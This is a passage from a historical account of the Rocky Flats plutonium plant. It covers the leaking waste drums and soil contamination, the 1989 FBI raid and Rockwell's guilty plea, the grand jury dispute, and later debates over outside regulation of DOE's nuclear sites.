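Machinists cooled and lubricated plutonium with oil as they cut it, then cleaned the parts with a solvent, carbon tetrachloride. The used liquids contained fine particles of plutonium. The plant had no good way to dispose of the liquids, so from 1958 it stored them in steel drums in an open field. According to the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment's *Citizen Summary 903 Area* (1999), the field eventually held more than 5,000 drums containing over 200,000 gallons. Acid formed in the waste and ate through the steel, and weeds grew through the bottoms of some drums.

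The sources disagree about when the plant discovered that the drums were leaking. The Department of Energy dates the discovery of a leak to 1959 and of large-scale leaking to 1967. According to Colorado's summary, the staff recognized the contamination as significant by 1962 and reported "highly plutonium contaminated" rabbits nearby in the mid-1960s. The AEC gave 1964 as the date of the first leak. Some of these dates may refer to different stages of the same problem. Even if the AEC's date is right, three years passed before the plant began removing the drums.

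Removing the drums made the contamination worse. Workers finished shipping them to Idaho in 1968 but left the contaminated soil uncovered, and the next year crews cleared rocks from the field and graded it. Five windstorms between December 1968 and April 1969, with gusts of up to 125 miles an hour in nearby Boulder, blew much of the loose soil away. Colorado's researchers estimated that the wind carried between 25 and 200 grams of plutonium off the site, most likely about 52 grams, or 3.7 curies. The plant did not finish covering the field with asphalt until November 1969.

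The plant required its staff to report accidents, and its database listed about 1,767 of them. ChemRisk found that the database omitted the leaking drums because it did not include "as found conditions," meaning contamination that somebody came across rather than an event. *Evaluation of Historical Environmental Data* (1999) reports that the later state study concluded the drums caused the largest contamination near the plant.

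### The soil samples of Martell and Poet

Edward Martell was a radiochemist in Boulder who had observed bomb tests in the Pacific as an Army radiation specialist. After the 1969 fire, he and Stewart Poet collected surface soil from around the plant and measured the plutonium in it to find out whether any had escaped. Bomb tests had already left a little plutonium in soil everywhere, so a release from the plant would show up as an amount well above this background.

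Geesaman (1972), in *Plutonium and Public Health*, writes that their results suggested contamination orders of magnitude larger than the plant's measured exhaust releases would have produced. On January 13, 1970, Martell and his colleagues on the Colorado Committee for Environmental Information sent the results to Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman.

The AEC replied in a press release in February. It accepted that there was plutonium outside the plant but denied that there was any reason to worry about public health. Martell and Poet had set out to investigate a fire, but the AEC named leaking drums as the probable source. Geesaman thought this reply distorted the matter. The press release was also the AEC's first admission of the leaks, which by DOE's own dating had been discovered 11 years earlier.

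The AEC also sent two scientists from its New York laboratory, P. W. Krey and E. P. Hardy, to take their own soil samples. They dug to a depth of 20 centimeters at 33 sites up to 40 miles away, dissolved out the plutonium with acid and measured its radioactivity. The AEC's *Plutonium in Soil Around the Rocky Flats Plant* (1970) gives the results in millicuries (thousandths of a curie) per square kilometer.

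| Place | Plutonium-239 (millicuries per square kilometer) |
|---|---|
| Plant property, near the east fence | 1,950 |
| Great Western Reservoir, east of the plant | about 50 |
| Sites about 40 miles away | about 2 |
| Estimated fallout from bomb tests | 1.5 |

The reservoir supplied drinking water to the town of Broomfield. The soil there held about 30 times as much plutonium as fallout would have left, although the fallout figure came from a single sample taken in 1965.

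Krey and Hardy estimated that 2.6 curies of the plant's plutonium, and possibly as much as 5.8, lay on land outside the AEC's control. The lower figure is nearly 70 times the 0.038 curies that the plant's stack monitors had recorded between 1953 and 1968. Martell and Poet were therefore right that the official releases could not account for the plutonium in the ground.

The two AEC scientists then traced the plutonium to the drum field. They ruled out the 1969 fire because the wind that day had blown almost directly away from the contaminated area, which stretched east. Some of the plutonium was also 13 centimeters down, too deep to have arrived only a few months earlier. The wind did not rule out the 1957 fire, but burning plutonium makes extremely fine particles that should travel a long way, and the contamination fell off sharply with distance. Coarse soil from the drum field would have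 fallen to the ground quickly, and the strongest winds came from the west, carrying it east.

This was a good argument, and Colorado's later estimate of 3.7 curies from the drum field fits the AEC's measurements. But the argument explains the plutonium in the soil near the plant better than it explains the total that escaped. DOE later attributed 99 percent of the plutonium that had left the site to the drums, while critics suspected that the fires had contributed more. If the 1957 fire really released 11 curies or more, most of it must have drifted beyond the area where Krey and Hardy could tell it from fallout.

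The AEC and Martell continued to disagree about the risk, partly because the amount of plutonium in a square kilometer of soil is not enough to determine how much people will inhale. Wind picks up dust from the surface. If all the plutonium is in the top centimeter, a soil sample that mixes in the 19 centimeters below will contain one-twentieth as much plutonium per gram, even though the dust is just as dangerous.

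Colorado set a limit for plutonium in soil in January 1973 and declared land that exceeded it unfit for homes or businesses. Within two months the state had raised the limit tenfold and dropped the ban, according to *Public Awareness and Resistance to Rocky Flats*, a history by the campaign group Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship. In 1974 the AEC bought more than 4,500 acres around the plant for about $6 million. The group points out that most of the land that exceeded even the new limit was now federal property, where the state could not enforce the limit. The purchase also protected people by keeping houses off the most contaminated land.

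### Tritium in Broomfield's water

On April 24, 1973, Al Hazle of the Colorado Department of Health found tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen used in bombs, in Great Western Reservoir. Rocky Flats was not supposed to have any tritium. The state told the AEC but not the people who got their drinking water from the reservoir.

The AEC and Dow denied for months that the plant was the source of the tritium, though they had not analyzed the reservoir, according to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship. In September the governor disclosed the finding. The AEC then investigated and found that its Livermore laboratory in California had mistakenly sent contaminated scrap to the plant. The state considered the tritium harmless, but Martell strongly disagreed.

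The plant began checking incoming shipments for this kind of radiation and built dams to hold back storm water for testing. It made these changes after a state laboratory found what the plant had missed, even though the state had no authority over the plant's radioactive material. But the state could detect only what had already left the site, and the drums had leaked for years on federal land before any outsider could have sampled the contamination. In this case the state also kept quiet for about five months.

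The year's events do not seem to have hurt Dow's workers financially. According to the Department of Energy, each Rocky Flats employee received a bonus in 1974 worth 6.5 percent of the previous year's base pay, for superior performance in safety, environmental control, production and energy saving. Dow soon announced that it would not seek to renew its contract, and Rockwell took over in 1975.

### Did it make people ill?

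In 1979 Carl Johnson, who ran the Jefferson County health department, reported more cancer near Rocky Flats than elsewhere. Two years later DOE released a study showing that the plant's male employees had lower cancer rates than a national comparison group. The study did not address Johnson's finding, which was about the plant's neighbors. The comparison may also understate the risk to workers, because employed people are usually healthier than the general population, which includes people too ill to work.

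The most thorough investigation was the state's study of past exposures, which ran from 1990 to 1999. DOE paid for it, the state's health department administered it, and a 12-member panel appointed by the governor oversaw it. In the first phase, ChemRisk looked at more than 8,000 chemicals and radioactive substances. It spent nearly its whole budget searching for records, many of them in unindexed boxes. It found no sign of a major accident that the plant had kept entirely hidden, which counts against the worst suspicions about it.

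The second contractor, Radiological Assessments Corporation, found in its *Rocky Flats Historical Public Exposures Project* that people were exposed mainly by inhaling plutonium from routine operations, the 1957 fire and the drum field. High Country News reported that the study found a low risk to the public.

The researchers had calculated the cancers that the releases were likely to cause, but had not counted actual cancers among the neighbors. John Till, who led the second phase, argued that it made sense to work out the doses first, because otherwise epidemiologists would not know which diseases to look for and might miss a real effect among the ordinary cases. The researchers also lacked good environmental measurements for the years of the highest releases, and monitoring by the state and other outsiders began only after the 1969 fire.

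The evidence points to a small risk for most neighbors, as it does at Hanford, but it cannot rule out harm to a few people who breathed a lot of dust in the late 1960s.

### The property owners' lawsuits

Landowners near the plant could claim that plutonium had damaged their property without showing that anyone was ill. A first group sued in 1975 and settled in the mid-1980s. A much larger group sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990, after the FBI raid, in a case known as Cook. The court decided which properties belonged in the case by using the contamination map that Krey and Hardy had drawn for the AEC 20 years earlier.

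A jury found for the owners in 2006. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2010, but in 2015 it ruled that the owners could still recover damages under Colorado law. The companies settled in 2016 for $375 million. The government had indemnified the companies, as it had at Hanford.

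## The 1989 FBI raid on Rocky Flats and the prosecution that followed

Before 1989, neither Colorado nor EPA had brought a significant civil enforcement case against Rocky Flats. Hassler (1994), a former member of the prosecution team, makes this point in defense of the prosecutors in *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions*. The FBI opened a criminal investigation instead. Rockwell pleaded guilty, no individual was charged, and the prosecutors and grand jurors quarreled publicly.

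### How the case began

Jim Stone, an engineer who had worked at the plant, gave the FBI documents about Rockwell's practices in 1986, according to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado. The investigation began in May 1987 and became a joint inquiry with the EPA. Jon Lipsky, who worked on environmental cases in the Denver office, led it for the FBI.

The FBI justified its search mainly with papers from the state's files, including a hazardous waste permit application that DOE and Rockwell had submitted to the Colorado Department of Health after the 1984 ruling on Oak Ridge. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), the citizens' panel that later heard the evidence, wrote that the application showed the plant was breaking the law, both by what it contained and by what it left out. The state did not act on the application. The permit law still helped the investigation, because it made DOE and Rockwell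 sign statements that an investigator could compare with the facts.

DOE's own inspectors had also found many problems. GAO told Congress in October 1988 that three safety appraisals since 1986 had produced 230 recommendations. That month DOE closed Building 771, where the plant recovered plutonium from scrap, after three of its inspectors walked in without protective clothing because the warning sign was covered. In December DOE ranked the groundwater at Rocky Flats as the greatest environmental hazard at any of its sites.

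Building 771 also housed an incinerator, and the FBI wanted to know whether Rockwell was running it during the closure. On three nights in December 1988, agents flew over the plant with infrared equipment and concluded that the incinerator was running. Infrared equipment can show that a building is warm but not what is burning inside.

### The affidavit

To get a search warrant, an agent has to persuade a judge or magistrate that there is probably evidence of a crime at the place. Lipsky did this in a sworn statement of 116 pages. A magistrate unsealed it three days after the search, when a newspaper challenged the secrecy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerial Photos Spotted Peril at A-Plant, Affidavit Shows*, Lipsky made these main allegations:

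- Rockwell had illegally burned hazardous waste in Building 771, including while DOE had the building closed.
- It had discharged pollutants into a creek illegally and dumped hazardous waste without a permit.
- In November 1985 Rockwell and DOE officials had falsely certified that the plant's groundwater monitoring complied with RCRA. They knew that contamination was serious and that the monitoring was deficient.
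- In May 1987 DOE had awarded Rockwell an $8.6 million bonus and given it high marks for safety and waste handling. Other DOE findings said that Rockwell had significant problems controlling contamination and had given the department "erroneous and incomplete reports."

The third and fourth allegations made DOE itself a suspect. If Lipsky was right, the department had known about illegal practices, certified that the plant complied with the law, and paid the company extra.

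### The search and the end of production

At 9 a.m. on June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and EPA entered Rocky Flats in protective clothing. The press put their number between 75 and nearly 100. Other agents searched DOE's office in Albuquerque, which supervised the plant. The agents took 135 boxes of records from Rocky Flats and 49 from Albuquerque, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*.

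The Justice Department said the search did not endanger national security, because the agents wanted documents and samples related to waste, not the manufacturing process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Plant Target of Federal Raid*. DOE had often cited national security when it turned away environmental inspectors. The raid suggests that outsiders could have examined the waste years earlier without learning how to make a bomb core.

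Governor Roy Romer learned of the raid that afternoon. He had toured the plant twice and said he had thought past mistakes "had been cleared up." The next day his health department announced it had found 25 environmental violations there.

The agents did not shut down any part of the plant. But that fall Rockwell's national director of environmental affairs advised its chairman that running the plant at all would expose the company to prosecution. RCRA made it a crime to produce mixed waste without a permitted place to store it permanently, and no site in the country had such a permit for low-level mixed waste. Rockwell gave up the contract at the end of 1989, and EG&G took over.

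The plant shipped its last core in December 1989. It had a storage problem as well as a legal one, because Idaho's governor was refusing to take more of its waste. By February 1990, production was shut down and DOE was looking for ways to stay under the site's limit on stored waste, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1990). Energy Secretary James Watkins closed the plant for good in January 1992. The threat of prosecution drove Rockwell out, but it is less clear how much it contributed to the end of production.

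### The bonuses

Lipsky's point about the bonuses was the easiest to check. *DOE's award fees at Rocky Flats* (GAO, 1989) found that Rockwell received about $26.8 million in award fees in fiscal years 1986 to 1988, 84 percent of the maximum. It concluded that DOE had played down safety and environmental problems and given more weight to production. DOE headquarters did not review or approve the ratings behind the fees.

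The grand jurors later described how DOE arrived at the ratings. Twice a year Rockwell drafted a report recommending its own bonus. DOE's plant manager sent the draft back for small revisions, then forwarded it on DOE letterhead to DOE's Albuquerque office, which approved it.

The jurors also wrote that DOE had left environmental compliance out of the criteria for the bonus, and they thought Rockwell could earn it most easily by putting production goals first. The jurors' account of the criteria is hard to reconcile with Lipsky's claim that DOE had praised the plant's waste handling.

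After the audit, DOE required headquarters to agree to each award and added a contract clause that let officials withhold fees for poor safety or environmental performance, according to GAO. In EG&G's first rating, DOE found significant deficiencies and marginal performance on safety, health and the environment, but still rated the company "good" overall and paid it slightly more than $1.7 million. GAO concluded in March 1992 that some of the old problems persisted.

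### What the grand jurors found

A federal grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a crime. It meets in secret and hears the prosecutors' witnesses, with no judge presiding and no defense lawyer to question them. On August 1, 1989, Judge Sherman Finesilver swore in 23 people to investigate Rocky Flats, including a rancher, a hairdresser, a bus driver and a lawyer. They met for a week each month for about two years, heard 110 witnesses and saw more than 2,000 exhibits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats*.

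Early in 1992 the grand jurors wrote a report without the prosecutors' help. No court ever tried its accusations, and the people it accuses never had the chance to cross-examine the witnesses. Its most useful pages describe how the plant avoided supervision.

**Who controlled the information.** Rocky Flats had about 6,000 workers. When a new DOE manager arrived in November 1985, the department had about 55 employees there, two of whom worked on environmental and safety issues, both part-time. In his first week, he signed a long permit application he had not read. DOE did not independently check Rockwell's environmental data, and it relied on Rockwell for everything it told the public on the subject. When Rockwell wanted to tell EPA, the state or a reporter something, it usually drafted a letter, and a DOE employee had it retyped on DOE letterhead and mailed it.

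DOE therefore did not know about much of what went on at Rocky Flats, as seems to have been the case at Savannah River. But the jurors also found that when Rockwell did warn DOE officials of a possible violation, the officials ignored the warning, helped to excuse the practice or joined in concealing it.

From January 1985 until the raid, DOE refused virtually all requests by EPA and the state to inspect the plant, citing national security or a lack of jurisdiction. In 1987 it applied for a permit for a new kind of incinerator, then refused to let EPA inspect the incinerator to check the application. One of DOE's own inspectors, John Krupar, testified that after he reported leaking waste containers, Rockwell's manager put up a fence to keep him away from them.

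The jurors thought that Rockwell had good reason to fear inspectors. It held about 4,500 drums of plutonium-bearing "residues," some of them more than 20 years old. DOE said the residues were not waste, because the plant would one day recover the plutonium. But no process existed for recovering it from the incinerator ash, which made up much of the material. Dow had spent $50 million on such a process in 1971 and abandoned it. An inspector could quickly have seen the drums, many of which had rusted and some of which blocked the emergency exits in one room.

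State regulators achieved little at Rocky Flats. The state health department knew by November 1985 that the plant was violating RCRA and the Clean Water Act, but it did not publicize the violations or seek criminal charges. In December 1987 Rockwell notified the department that thousands of blocks of mixed waste were standing outdoors, but the state employee responsible did not notice until a container spilled five months later. When the state learned that Rockwell was spraying waste water over old burial trenches, it wrote letters and added the matter to a list for the next permit negotiation. The official in charge never visited the field.

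EPA learned about the spraying in the summer of 1988 and took 18 months to ask whether it was legal. Its regional supervisor for hazardous waste admitted to the jurors that EPA would not have let a private company break the law so badly for so long. He said EPA was unable to act because it could not take DOE to court.

That defense has some merit, since the Justice Department had ruled out such suits in 1985. But EPA could write a letter or ask to see the spraying records without suing, and the state was free to sue. The jurors thought that both regulators preferred easier cases, with simpler politics and opponents who fought less hard. They said DOE had learned this before the raid and took advantage of it.

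DOE still had the upper hand in 1991, when the agencies negotiated a third compliance agreement for the plant. It would not accept penalties for violations and hinted that EG&G would leave if the agreement included them. EPA's regional administrator refused to sign without penalties. His superiors in Washington took the decision away from him, and EPA's deputy administrator signed an agreement with no penalties and no deadline for the plant to comply with the law. The jurors called DOE "a self-regulating agency, which is above the law."

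### What Rockwell admitted

In March 1992 Rockwell agreed to plead guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors under RCRA and the Clean Water Act. Most of the charges concerned pondcrete and spraying.

Pondcrete was a mixture of cement and sludge from the plant's evaporation ponds. Workers poured it into large cardboard boxes with plastic liners, expecting it to set into blocks for burial in Nevada. Much of it stayed as soft as modeling clay. In 1987 staff at the Nevada site learned that pondcrete contained banned substances and the shipments stopped, so the boxes piled up outdoors, stacked up to three high under tarpaulins. Some collapsed, and wind and rain carried the contents toward the plant's ponds. By June 1989 Rockwell had made more than 17,000 blocks of pondcrete and a similar product called saltcrete. A chemical operator testified that his foreman had told him to cap the soft blocks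 with concrete to fool inspectors.

DOE shared the blame for the pondcrete spills. Rockwell reported the first one in May 1988, but according to the jurors, the department did nothing until April 1989. It also refused Rockwell's request for money to build shelters over the boxes.

Rockwell disposed of treated sewage water by spraying it over fields, because it feared the public's reaction to sending the water straight down the creeks toward the reservoirs of Broomfield and Westminster. The jurors reported an average of 68 million gallons on 17 acres, apparently each year, which would cover the fields to a depth of about 12 feet. Much of the water ran off into the same creeks. Rockwell kept spraying in blizzards, when the ground was frozen, although the manager in charge of the system had recommended stopping.

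In February 1989 chromic acid, a toxic chemical from metal finishing, leaked into the sewage plant and killed the bacteria that treated the sewage. On February 23, workers saw a green fluid arriving at the plant. Before anyone had identified it, Rockwell began spraying it onto a frozen field, where it could run toward Broomfield's water supply. DOE asked the company to stop, but it continued. Rockwell told the state and EPA on February 28.

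Rockwell also admitted to treating waste in a pond that was officially closed, storing sludge illegally, and making illegal discharges from the sewage plant and ponds. It paid a fine of $18.5 million, equal to about two years of its award fees. The prosecutors said the fine was four times the previous record for hazardous waste and the first DOE contractor's fine that taxpayers had not paid.

### The indictments that prosecutors would not sign

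By August 1991 the grand jurors wanted to indict Rockwell, EG&G, five Rockwell managers and three DOE managers. They also wanted to publish a report on everyone who had failed to control the plant. They did not know that the prosecutors had been negotiating with Rockwell for nine months.

Ken Fimberg, the lead prosecutor in Denver, supported a report and had expected one since the case began. Barry Hartman, who ran the Justice Department's environment division, argued that the law allowed such reports only on organized crime. Hartman said he had simply read the statute, but he was also paying some attention to DOE's reputation. In March 1992 he wrote to the attorney general that his office had tried to get the Denver prosecutors to attribute DOE's failures to attitudes that predated Secretary Watkins.

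Hartman won in November 1991. Fimberg and Mike Norton, the US attorney in Denver, told the jurors that there would be no report and that the settlement would include no charges against individuals. Norton said he would not sign the jurors' indictments, which had no effect without his signature. The jurors wrote their report anyway, and 19 of them signed it in February.

In March the prosecutors, Norton and Fimberg, asked the grand jurors to endorse a 128-page statement of the government's case. The jurors voted eight to seven against it, and their foreman, a rancher named Wes McKinley, gave the judge their own report. Norton then filed the ten charges himself.

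### The prosecutors' reasons

Norton told Congress that the government had charged "the most serious crimes for which we have readily provable evidence." Fimberg explained that he had expected to find individuals secretly dumping waste but instead found practices that the whole institution accepted. "How do you indict a culture?" he asked. The main waste law had taken effect only in 1980, and lawyers had argued for most of the decade about whether it covered bomb plants.

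The prosecutors also pointed out that the plant could not have operated legally, because nobody had a lawful way to dispose of its mixed waste. The regulators and Congress knew this. At trial, a defense lawyer would surely have asked the jury why a plant supervisor should go to prison for something several federal agencies had tolerated.

Howard Wolpe, who chaired the House subcommittee that investigated the settlement, compared Fimberg's argument to the defense at Nuremberg. He said that a culture is only a set of individuals acting on certain values, and that the purpose of law is to change behavior. His subcommittee said in a report published in January 1993 that the prosecutors had bargained away the truth. It also blamed officials in Washington who had "appeared to place little value on environmental crimes," as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes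 Deal With Bomb Plant*.

The subcommittee made a weak argument when it blamed Washington for the size of the fine. It said that prosecutors from headquarters would have settled for $1 million to $6 million, while Denver's lead attorney wanted $20 million or more. According to Hassler, who worked on the case, the prosecutor who favored $1 million was in the Denver office, and the subcommittee had mistaken him for a Washington employee. Hassler cites the US attorney for this. The two lawyers from headquarters wanted $4 million to $6 million. Hassler also notes that the subcommittee turned down an offer by Rockwell's lawyer to discuss the case.

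The House subcommittee had a better argument about the charges that were never brought. Its counsel, Edith Holleman, thought the prosecutors should have pursued false statements, which are easier to prove than secret dumping. Calhoun reports in *Wake-up Call* that Lipsky testified he had substantial evidence against the plant's top three levels of managers. Norton insisted that the government had not given up any charges against individuals in the plea bargain. Fimberg first said much the same, then conceded that without the settlement "we would have wrestled further" over them.

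The groundwater certificate looks like the strongest basis for a charge. By November 1985 a court had already held that RCRA covered chemical waste at DOE's plants, so the law was clearer than it was for mixed waste. But a prosecutor would still have had to prove what each signer knew. DOE's plant manager had signed that month's permit application without reading it, which a trial jury might well have considered careless rather than dishonest. Rockwell's habit of drafting DOE's letters would also have helped the company, which could claim that the government had approved its actions.

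The Justice Department later reviewed its own handling of the case and called the agreement "an appropriate exercise of prosecutorial discretion," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats*. Wolpe responded, "What would you expect?"

### Which allegations held up

| Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rockwell stored pondcrete illegally, oversprayed its fields and mishandled the chromic acid | Rockwell pleaded guilty |
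| DOE paid large bonuses despite serious problems | GAO's audit confirmed it |
| The plant stored residues without a permit | A federal judge agreed in a civil case; prosecutors brought no charge |
| Rockwell burned hazardous waste without a permit | Prosecutors agreed that it had burned the waste but brought no charge |
| Rockwell secretly ran the incinerator during the shutdown | Prosecutors concluded that it had not; Lipsky disagreed |
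| Officials falsely certified the groundwater monitoring | Prosecutors brought no charge |
| The plant endangered its neighbors | The grand jurors did not investigate health risks |

The allegation of secret burning drew the most attention but has the least support. After years of investigation, the prosecution team stated that Rockwell had not run the incinerator in violation of DOE's shutdown order. Lipsky still believed that it had, but Hassler says the leading prosecutors from Denver and Washington and the lead EPA agent all disagreed with him. Calhoun writes that Rockwell demanded the government's statement as a condition of the settlement, which weakens it as evidence. Nobody has published proof of what was burning on those three December nights.

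The grand jurors said that Rockwell had used the incinerator openly inside the plant from 1980 to 1989 to shrink the volume of its waste by as much as 90 percent, so their accusation did not depend on secret burning. Workers lit the incinerator by throwing in burning newsprint. DOE and Rockwell had told the state in 1985 that it did not burn hazardous waste, and studies had shown that no modification could make it meet RCRA's standards.

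The prosecutors accepted most of this. They wrote in their statement of the case that the incinerator had not recovered any plutonium since at least 1980, although plutonium recovery was the reason given for exempting it. They declined to charge the contractor for the burning because DOE had endorsed and directed it "at a broad institutional level." According to Baird's *The secret's out*, they also argued in their reply to the jurors' report that the burning was not illegal, because the rules were in dispute.

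Prosecutors found no effects beyond the plant's boundary from the conduct to which Rockwell pleaded guilty, but they said they had not surveyed public health generally. The US attorney's office said the contaminated groundwater did not "pose a near-term serious threat" to the reservoirs. Jurors heard testimony that radioactive material had reached drinking water supplies, but a prosecutor told them they could not indict anyone for it because the Clean Water Act did not cover such material.

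The case was also the only one of its kind. In 1992 one of the prosecutors told Congress that at least two other DOE sites were worse than Rocky Flats, and that no other US attorney had been willing to pursue cases against them. According to Hassler's figures, the largest fine at any DOE site before the plea had been about $100,000.

### What is still sealed

Judge Finesilver sealed the grand jurors' report in September 1992. Within days a Denver weekly, Westword, published excerpts from a leaked copy, and the judge called for an investigation of the leak. In January 1993 he released an edited version with the government's point-by-point reply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury's Accusations in A-Plant Case Released*. He withheld the names of the eight people the jurors had wanted to charge.

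Hassler reports that the judge objected to the full text because it accused identifiable people, repeated rumors and made charges that the evidence did not sufficiently support. Holleman, who sympathized with the jurors, also thought it was not fit to publish. Fimberg believed the jurors could have written a sound report with his help, but the Justice Department had forbidden him to help them and then criticized the result.

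Activists have since posted online what they say is the complete report. The underlying evidence is much harder to get. After the site became a wildlife refuge, seven advocacy groups petitioned a federal court to open records of the grand jury's investigation, according to the Exchange Monitor. They thought the records might show where plutonium remained in the ground.

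## Outside checks since the late 1980s and how far they go

By the time the FBI searched Rocky Flats in June 1989, Congress had begun to give outsiders some power over the weapons plants. It passed two laws in 1988 and another in 1992. Under these laws, an independent board advises on nuclear safety and states can fine DOE over chemical waste, but DOE still makes the final decisions on radioactive hazards. In 1996 it promised to give up that authority, but it later reversed that decision.

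### What the reviewers found, 1987 to 1991

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, DOE asked the National Research Council to examine the reactors that made its plutonium and tritium. The council's committee reported in 1987 that DOE relied almost entirely on its contractors to find safety problems and propose solutions, largely because its staff knew much less about the plants. The committee recommended independent oversight from outside the department.

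GAO auditors were finding the same dependence elsewhere. Savannah River never reported some reactor events to headquarters, and contractors with serious safety problems received bonuses.

James Watkins, a retired admiral who became energy secretary in March 1989, accepted much of this. That June he said the department's culture had treated production and safety as incompatible goals. He sent groups of inspectors, known as Tiger Teams, to sites across the country, and over about three years they recorded thousands of shortcomings. The teams reported to Washington rather than to the field offices, which had been evaluating their own performance. But DOE was still inspecting itself, and the teams existed because Watkins wanted them.

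*Complex Cleanup* (1991), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found evidence of contamination at most, if not all, of the weapons sites. DOE had made serious efforts to understand the contamination only in the previous few years, and at most sites it would need at least five more years to map it. The department planned to spend more than $30 billion on cleanup and waste between 1992 and 1996, but most observers thought this would cover only the discovery phase. According to the report, DOE had "neither the capability nor the credibility" for some of the work.

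By 1991 DOE was saying that current contamination posed no imminent threat to the public. This may have been true, but analysts could not even rank the sites by risk, because the data did not exist. DOE also had trouble persuading people because it had lost credibility, partly by keeping quiet for 40 years about releases and their possible effects on health.

### A board that can only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988 to provide outside oversight. The board is supposed to have five members, all experts in nuclear safety, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. It covers about 100 facilities at 10 active DOE sites, and GAO describes it as the only federal agency that independently checks whether DOE adequately protects the public there.

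The board can review DOE's safety standards, investigate accidents and unsafe practices, and examine the design of new buildings. It keeps resident inspectors at some sites. Its main tool is a formal recommendation to the energy secretary, who must respond but may reject it. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends the recommendation to the President. It cannot license a plant, order a repair, impose a fine or stop work.

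Its influence therefore depends on seeing what happens inside the plants and putting the secretary's answers on record. That would have helped at Savannah River, where nobody outside knew to ask about the reactor accidents. It helps less when DOE knows about a hazard and decides to accept it.

In 2019, for example, the board recommended better protection for workers near the tritium plants at Savannah River, who could receive significant radiation doses in a severe accident such as a fire after an earthquake. DOE rejected the recommendation. In 2023 the board told DOE to report every year on the upgrades it was making, which kept attention on the hazard but did not oblige DOE to remove it.

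Workers can also take complaints to the board. After employees at the Pantex assembly plant raised concerns about the quality of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe, the board investigated and suggested 19 improvements to DOE in October 2025. In the 1980s, DOE sometimes passed such complaints back to the contractor.

### Fines for contractors, and then for DOE

In August 1988 Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act, the law under which the government indemnifies nuclear companies. It kept the indemnity for weapons contractors but let DOE fine them up to $100,000 a day for breaking nuclear safety rules.

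A fine of that size could have made reporting the corroded pipe less expensive for the contractor than silence. In the earlier made-up example, reporting cost the contractor $300,000 in fees, while silence cost it $100,000 on average, a one in ten chance of losing $1 million. If DOE also imposed the maximum fine for 30 days of concealment, $3 million, and the company had to pay it, the loss on discovery would rise to $4 million and the average cost of silence to $400,000.

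The law was weaker in practice. DOE could impose fines only for breaking formal rules, and at first it had hardly any such rules. Most of its safety requirements were internal orders, which bound a company only through its contract. The department did not issue its main enforceable rules until 1993 and 1994. Congress had also exempted several nonprofit contractors by name, including the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. In 2005 Congress replaced that exemption with a cap, which limited a nonprofit's fines to its fee for the year.

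The 1988 amendments also did little to change the chance that a violation would be discovered. DOE still had to find the violation, decide whether it mattered and choose the penalty, even though its own field office might have tolerated the practice.

The Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992 gave power to regulators outside the department. It allowed state fines for hazardous waste, which the Supreme Court had ruled against earlier that year in *Department of Energy v. Ohio*, a case about the Fernald foundry. It also let EPA issue hazardous waste orders to other federal agencies as it would to a private company, which the Justice Department had prevented.

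DOE still had nowhere to treat or bury much of its mixed waste legally, a problem that had helped Rockwell's managers avoid charges. Congress gave the department three years before states could fine it for storing this waste too long, and required it to draw up treatment plans for the states to approve. This let the states set dates for correcting a violation that could not be corrected immediately, rather than ignore it.

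The Act did not cover water pollution or radioactive material. A Colorado inspector could therefore penalize DOE for the solvent in a drum but not for the plutonium.

Congress can also take this power away from the states. In June 2026 New Mexico's top environmental official warned state legislators that the Trump administration could curtail the state's ability to oversee federal sites, especially Los Alamos, according to Raw Story's *Whistleblower sounds alarm as Trump moves to silence nuclear watchdogs* (2026).

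### The plan to end self-regulation

DOE's leaders came close to handing nuclear safety over to outside regulators as well. In 1993 they committed to outside regulation of worker safety, and in January 1995 Secretary O'Leary set up an advisory committee to consider the same for nuclear safety. John Ahearne, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, co-chaired it.

The committee argued that DOE and its predecessors had been able to put production ahead of the environment because they wrote and applied their own radiation rules, and that this had caused the contamination they were now paying to clean up. It expected outside regulation to improve safety and make the department more efficient, with savings that would justify the cost of changing the law. According to Grumbly (1996), the department's acting under secretary, the committee concluded that existing outside agencies should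 regulate essentially all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear sites.

O'Leary received the final report on January 19, 1996. She set up a task force under Grumbly, gave it 60 days to respond, and told it to plan the move to outside regulation. DOE then endorsed a ten-year phase-out of self-regulation and said it would immediately seek legislation to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and OSHA its regulators.

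One member of the committee would not endorse the report. Joseph DiNunno also sat on the DNFSB, and his dissenting statement, DiNunno (1995), is the most careful case against the plan. He agreed that in principle there was no longer any reason for DOE to regulate its own nuclear work, apart from some facilities that still supported the weapons. His objections were to the committee's reasoning and to the details:

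- **History.** Most of the contamination dated from before 1980, when few environmental laws applied to the plants. Those laws had since ended much of the self-regulation, so the real question was whether DOE needed more outside regulation than it already had. In cleanup work, he thought, the trouble was too many regulators with overlapping roles.
- **Cost.** The committee had not had time to compare costs with benefits, yet it asserted that the gains in safety and efficiency would pay for the change.
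- **Security.** Plutonium was crucial to the weapons program, so public hearings might have to be limited. He opposed letting citizens sue DOE and its contractors directly, and letting states set nuclear safety standards that differed from federal ones.
- **Choice of regulator.** He thought the committee's drafters were biased toward the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He would rather have enlarged the DNFSB, which was small, adaptable and already familiar with DOE's most dangerous work.

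DiNunno had a stake in the last point, since his own agency would have gained from it. The point about history is good for solvents and metals but weaker for plutonium and fission products, which the environmental laws mostly left to DOE.

The main disagreement was about how well an internal system could work. DiNunno saw no evidence that outside regulation would be much safer than "a well-executed internal ES&H [environment, safety and health] program with DNFSB oversight". That may well be right, but it assumes that DOE would run the program well and that the board could do its job. An agency that regulates itself has a good deal of control over both.

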